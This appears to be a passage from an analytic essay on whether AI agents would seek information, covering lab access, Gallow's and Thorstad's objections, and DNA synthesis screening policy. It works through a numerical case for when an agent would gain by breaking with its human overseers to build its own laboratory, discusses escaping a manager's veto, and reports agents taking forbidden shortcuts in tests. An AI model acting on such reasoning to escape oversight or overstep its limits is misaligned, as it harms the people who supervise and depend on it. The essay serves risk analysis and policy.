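An agent that needed new facts would often compete for the instruments that gather them, much as it would compete for chips. A telescope points in one direction at a time, a patient who joins one drug trial usually can't join another, and laboratory robots that are busy testing one agent's proteins can't test another's.

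Agents can also have reason to fight over secrets. Hirshleifer's trader profited from knowing next year's harvest only because the other traders didn't know it. An agent in that position would benefit from learning first and have a reason to keep everyone else ignorant.

### Ways of learning that harm people

Many ways of getting information, such as reading published papers or pointing a camera at the sky, harm nobody and take nothing from anyone. But an agent can also harm people simply by learning about them. Unlike stealing a computer, copying medical records doesn't deprive anyone of them, but it still harms the patients, who may never find out because nothing is missing.

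Experiments can be worse, because an experimenter has to change something. In Russell's story, the AI gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test its drugs. A less extreme agent might send millions of people different messages to learn which ones frighten them, or switch off part of a power grid to see what depends on it. An agent that lacked only processing power would have no reason to do either.

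### Needing other people's laboratories

An agent that needs laboratories has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who run them. It could use a stolen processor without the owner's help, but a clinical trial needs doctors to run it and patients who keep coming back. Such research is also slow, which gives people time to notice what the agent is doing.

This reason to cooperate lasts only while cooperation serves the AI's goal better than the alternatives. Bostrom warns that if his pi calculator came to expect to calculate more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating with it, its behaviour would change at once.

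The change might depend on how long an agent's project lasts and how likely the agent is to succeed if it breaks with people, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent can run 10 useful experiments a year in people's laboratories. If it breaks with them, it spends four years building its own laboratory and learns nothing in the meantime. It then has a 50 per cent chance of running 30 experiments a year; otherwise, people stop it and it runs none. Over *T* years, cooperating brings 10*T* experiments and breaking away brings an expected 15(*T* − 4). Cooperation is better if the project lasts less than 12 years. If the chance of success is only 30 per cent, cooperation is better however long the project lasts.

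But if robots could build the laboratory in one year and the chance of success were 90 per cent, breaking away would be better for any project longer than about 19 months. Better robots could therefore turn a cooperative agent into a hostile one without changing its goal. The calculation assumes that the agent values only experiments, so it leaves out any scruples that might hold the agent back. It also leaves out facts that only people can supply. An agent studying how patients respond to a drug would still need patients, although, as in Russell's story, it might not need their consent.

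*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's power to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent, whatever its goal. A laboratory manager who can refuse an experiment has this power, so the agent has some reason to want its own laboratory. But the paper acknowledges that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. The agent might try to escape the manager's control, or it might find it easier to earn her trust.

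### Gallow's objection

Gallow used the example of billionaires to argue that a thing can be useful without being worth pursuing. If a file is useful and an agent can open it in a moment, opening it is usually worthwhile. But a particle accelerator, like a billion dollars, could be useful and still not be worth the effort of getting it.

He then asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were random. In a one-off choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. In other decisions, he finds that the agent tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that lead to more choices later. He finds no general bias towards resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. An agent that improves its own thinking may even leave more to chance, since it can't foresee what it will then decide.

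The bias towards later choices favours gathering information, because the agent gets a separate choice after each possible result. This holds even though gathering information might seem to leave more to chance, since an agent that already knew what it would see would not need to look.

The umbrella example shows roughly how strong this effect is. Suppose rain is 50 per cent likely and a perfect forecast is free. In Gallow's model, the agent can care about whether it looked at the forecast, as well as about the rain and the umbrella. If the utilities of all the outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the agent takes the forecast about 58 per cent of the time. The figure was 75 per cent under Tarsney's assumptions because they left out agents that would rather not know.

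The argument that AI would seek information therefore survives Gallow's objection better than the argument that it would seek resources, but it supports only a slight tendency. Gallow stresses that being more likely to do something is different from being likely to do it. For example, people who have to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either.

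The bias towards later choices does not imply that bystanders are safe. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Agents with random desires tend to play. A dangerous experiment that would make further experiments possible has much the same structure. On the other hand, Gallow notes that a future without humans might offer an agent fewer choices, because people's decisions keep requiring it to make new ones. In such a future, the agent also could not question people or read new human research.

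### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad distinguishes Gallow's two claims from a third, stronger claim that agents would pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on this third claim. Thorstad argues that agents might find power useful and pursue it without going that far.

One of his targets is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It concerns an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. Across all the ways of reshuffling the rewards among the states, an action that keeps more states within reach is better at least as often as one that keeps fewer. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so Turner and colleagues concluded that agents would tend to avoid it.

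Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does nothing more harmful than count sheep. The theorem now implies that agents should tend to choose Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead regard all these states as much the same, then counting states was already a poor way to predict its behaviour before Dreamland was added.

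This objection is weak against the argument that AI would seek information, because that argument doesn't depend on counting possibilities. A book of a million random digits could contain any of an enormous number of sequences, but it is worthless to an agent unless some of those sequences would change what the agent does, which Good's theorem already takes into account.

Thorstad also objects that reshuffled rewards reveal little about agents that people have trained. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The reverse values are mathematically possible, but he didn't come close to having them. This objection is also weaker against the claim that AI would seek information. People train AI systems to write programs, diagnose patients and answer questions, and facts help with nearly all of these tasks. We can therefore expect such systems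 to seek information without assuming that their goals are random.

His main objection applies fully to information. Good's theorem concerns what a fact is worth to an agent, not what the agent would do to other people to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of states, which seek power but don't necessarily obliterate every competitor, since they may care at least a little about foreigners' welfare. Most states also spy on one another, but few have gone to war only to get information about a rival.

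Tarsney answers that an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power would find it very tempting, unless its prospects were already excellent or the attempt required it to give up a great deal. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. In this argument, information matters mainly as a means to power, such as by showing an agent how to defeat a security system. The case that agents will seek information is stronger than the case that they will seek resources, if seeking information means only looking things up, running tests and asking for access. But a need for information adds little to the argument that agents will disempower humanity, except where an agent would learn much faster without people's permission.

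### Counting chips and checking customers

Governments can control compute more easily than information. The most advanced AI chips come from a few manufacturers, and a building with thousands of them uses enough electricity to be noticed. Officials can count the chips, license their sale and, in an emergency, cut the power. The United States began restricting exports of these chips to China in 2022. Because chips are interchangeable, a limit on their number restricts everything an agent might do with them.

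Limiting the amount of information an agent can gather would achieve much less, because cameras, phones and databases are everywhere and a single password may matter more than a billion temperature readings. Whoever oversees an agent has to decide which files it may read and which sensors it may use, and keep a record of what it does. Although an official can switch off a data centre, nobody can reliably recall a secret once the agent has sent copies elsewhere.

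Laboratories lie between the two. They contain expensive equipment that is hard to copy, so a government can find and license many of them. But laboratories far outnumber makers of advanced chips and do very different kinds of work. A cloud laboratory, where robots run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, could give an AI experimental access without a robot of its own. The operator knows who its customers are and what they have requested, so the laboratory is a natural place for a check.

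The most developed checks of this kind are on synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. An AI that designs a new protein usually needs somebody to make the DNA that encodes it. A supplier that screens orders checks whether each one could contribute to something dangerous and whether the customer is legitimate.

US rules on nucleic acid synthesis screening have changed twice since 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes requirements that the White House science office attached to federal funding for life sciences research in April 2024. A May 2025 executive order directed agencies to revise or replace them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reports that the White House released a new national policy on 5 November 2026.

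The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main terms of a US policy on DNA screening in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Under the policy, which comes fully into force in October 2027, researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. These must not run jobs that a verified screening program hasn't authorised. NIST, the US standards agency, will write the standards and test the screening. Researchers who break the rules may lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years.

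The policy doesn't bind laboratories and companies that take no federal money. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would be a starting point. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). That month, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House science office to ask whether it planned tighter rules and what further authority it needed from Congress.

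Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have similar initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the United States.

These rules would only partly restrict an AI agent. An agent that ordered DNA from a certified supplier would need a verified customer to place or approve the order, which would give someone a chance to ask what it was for. But the policy covers only DNA and the machines that make it, so a cloud laboratory could test battery materials for an AI without any check under the policy. DNA screening is meant to catch only particular dangers, whereas chip controls limit how much an agent can compute for any purpose.

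Letting everything else through is convenient, and it also encourages AI agents to cooperate with laboratories. An agent has a reason to cooperate only if it gets something in return. In the office tasks described earlier, agents took forbidden shortcuts about nine times as often when they had no official route to finish the job. Turning away every AI customer would close the official route to laboratory work, but a laboratory could keep it open by checking each order, identifying the person responsible and keeping a record. Similarly, Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, while DNA remains cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.
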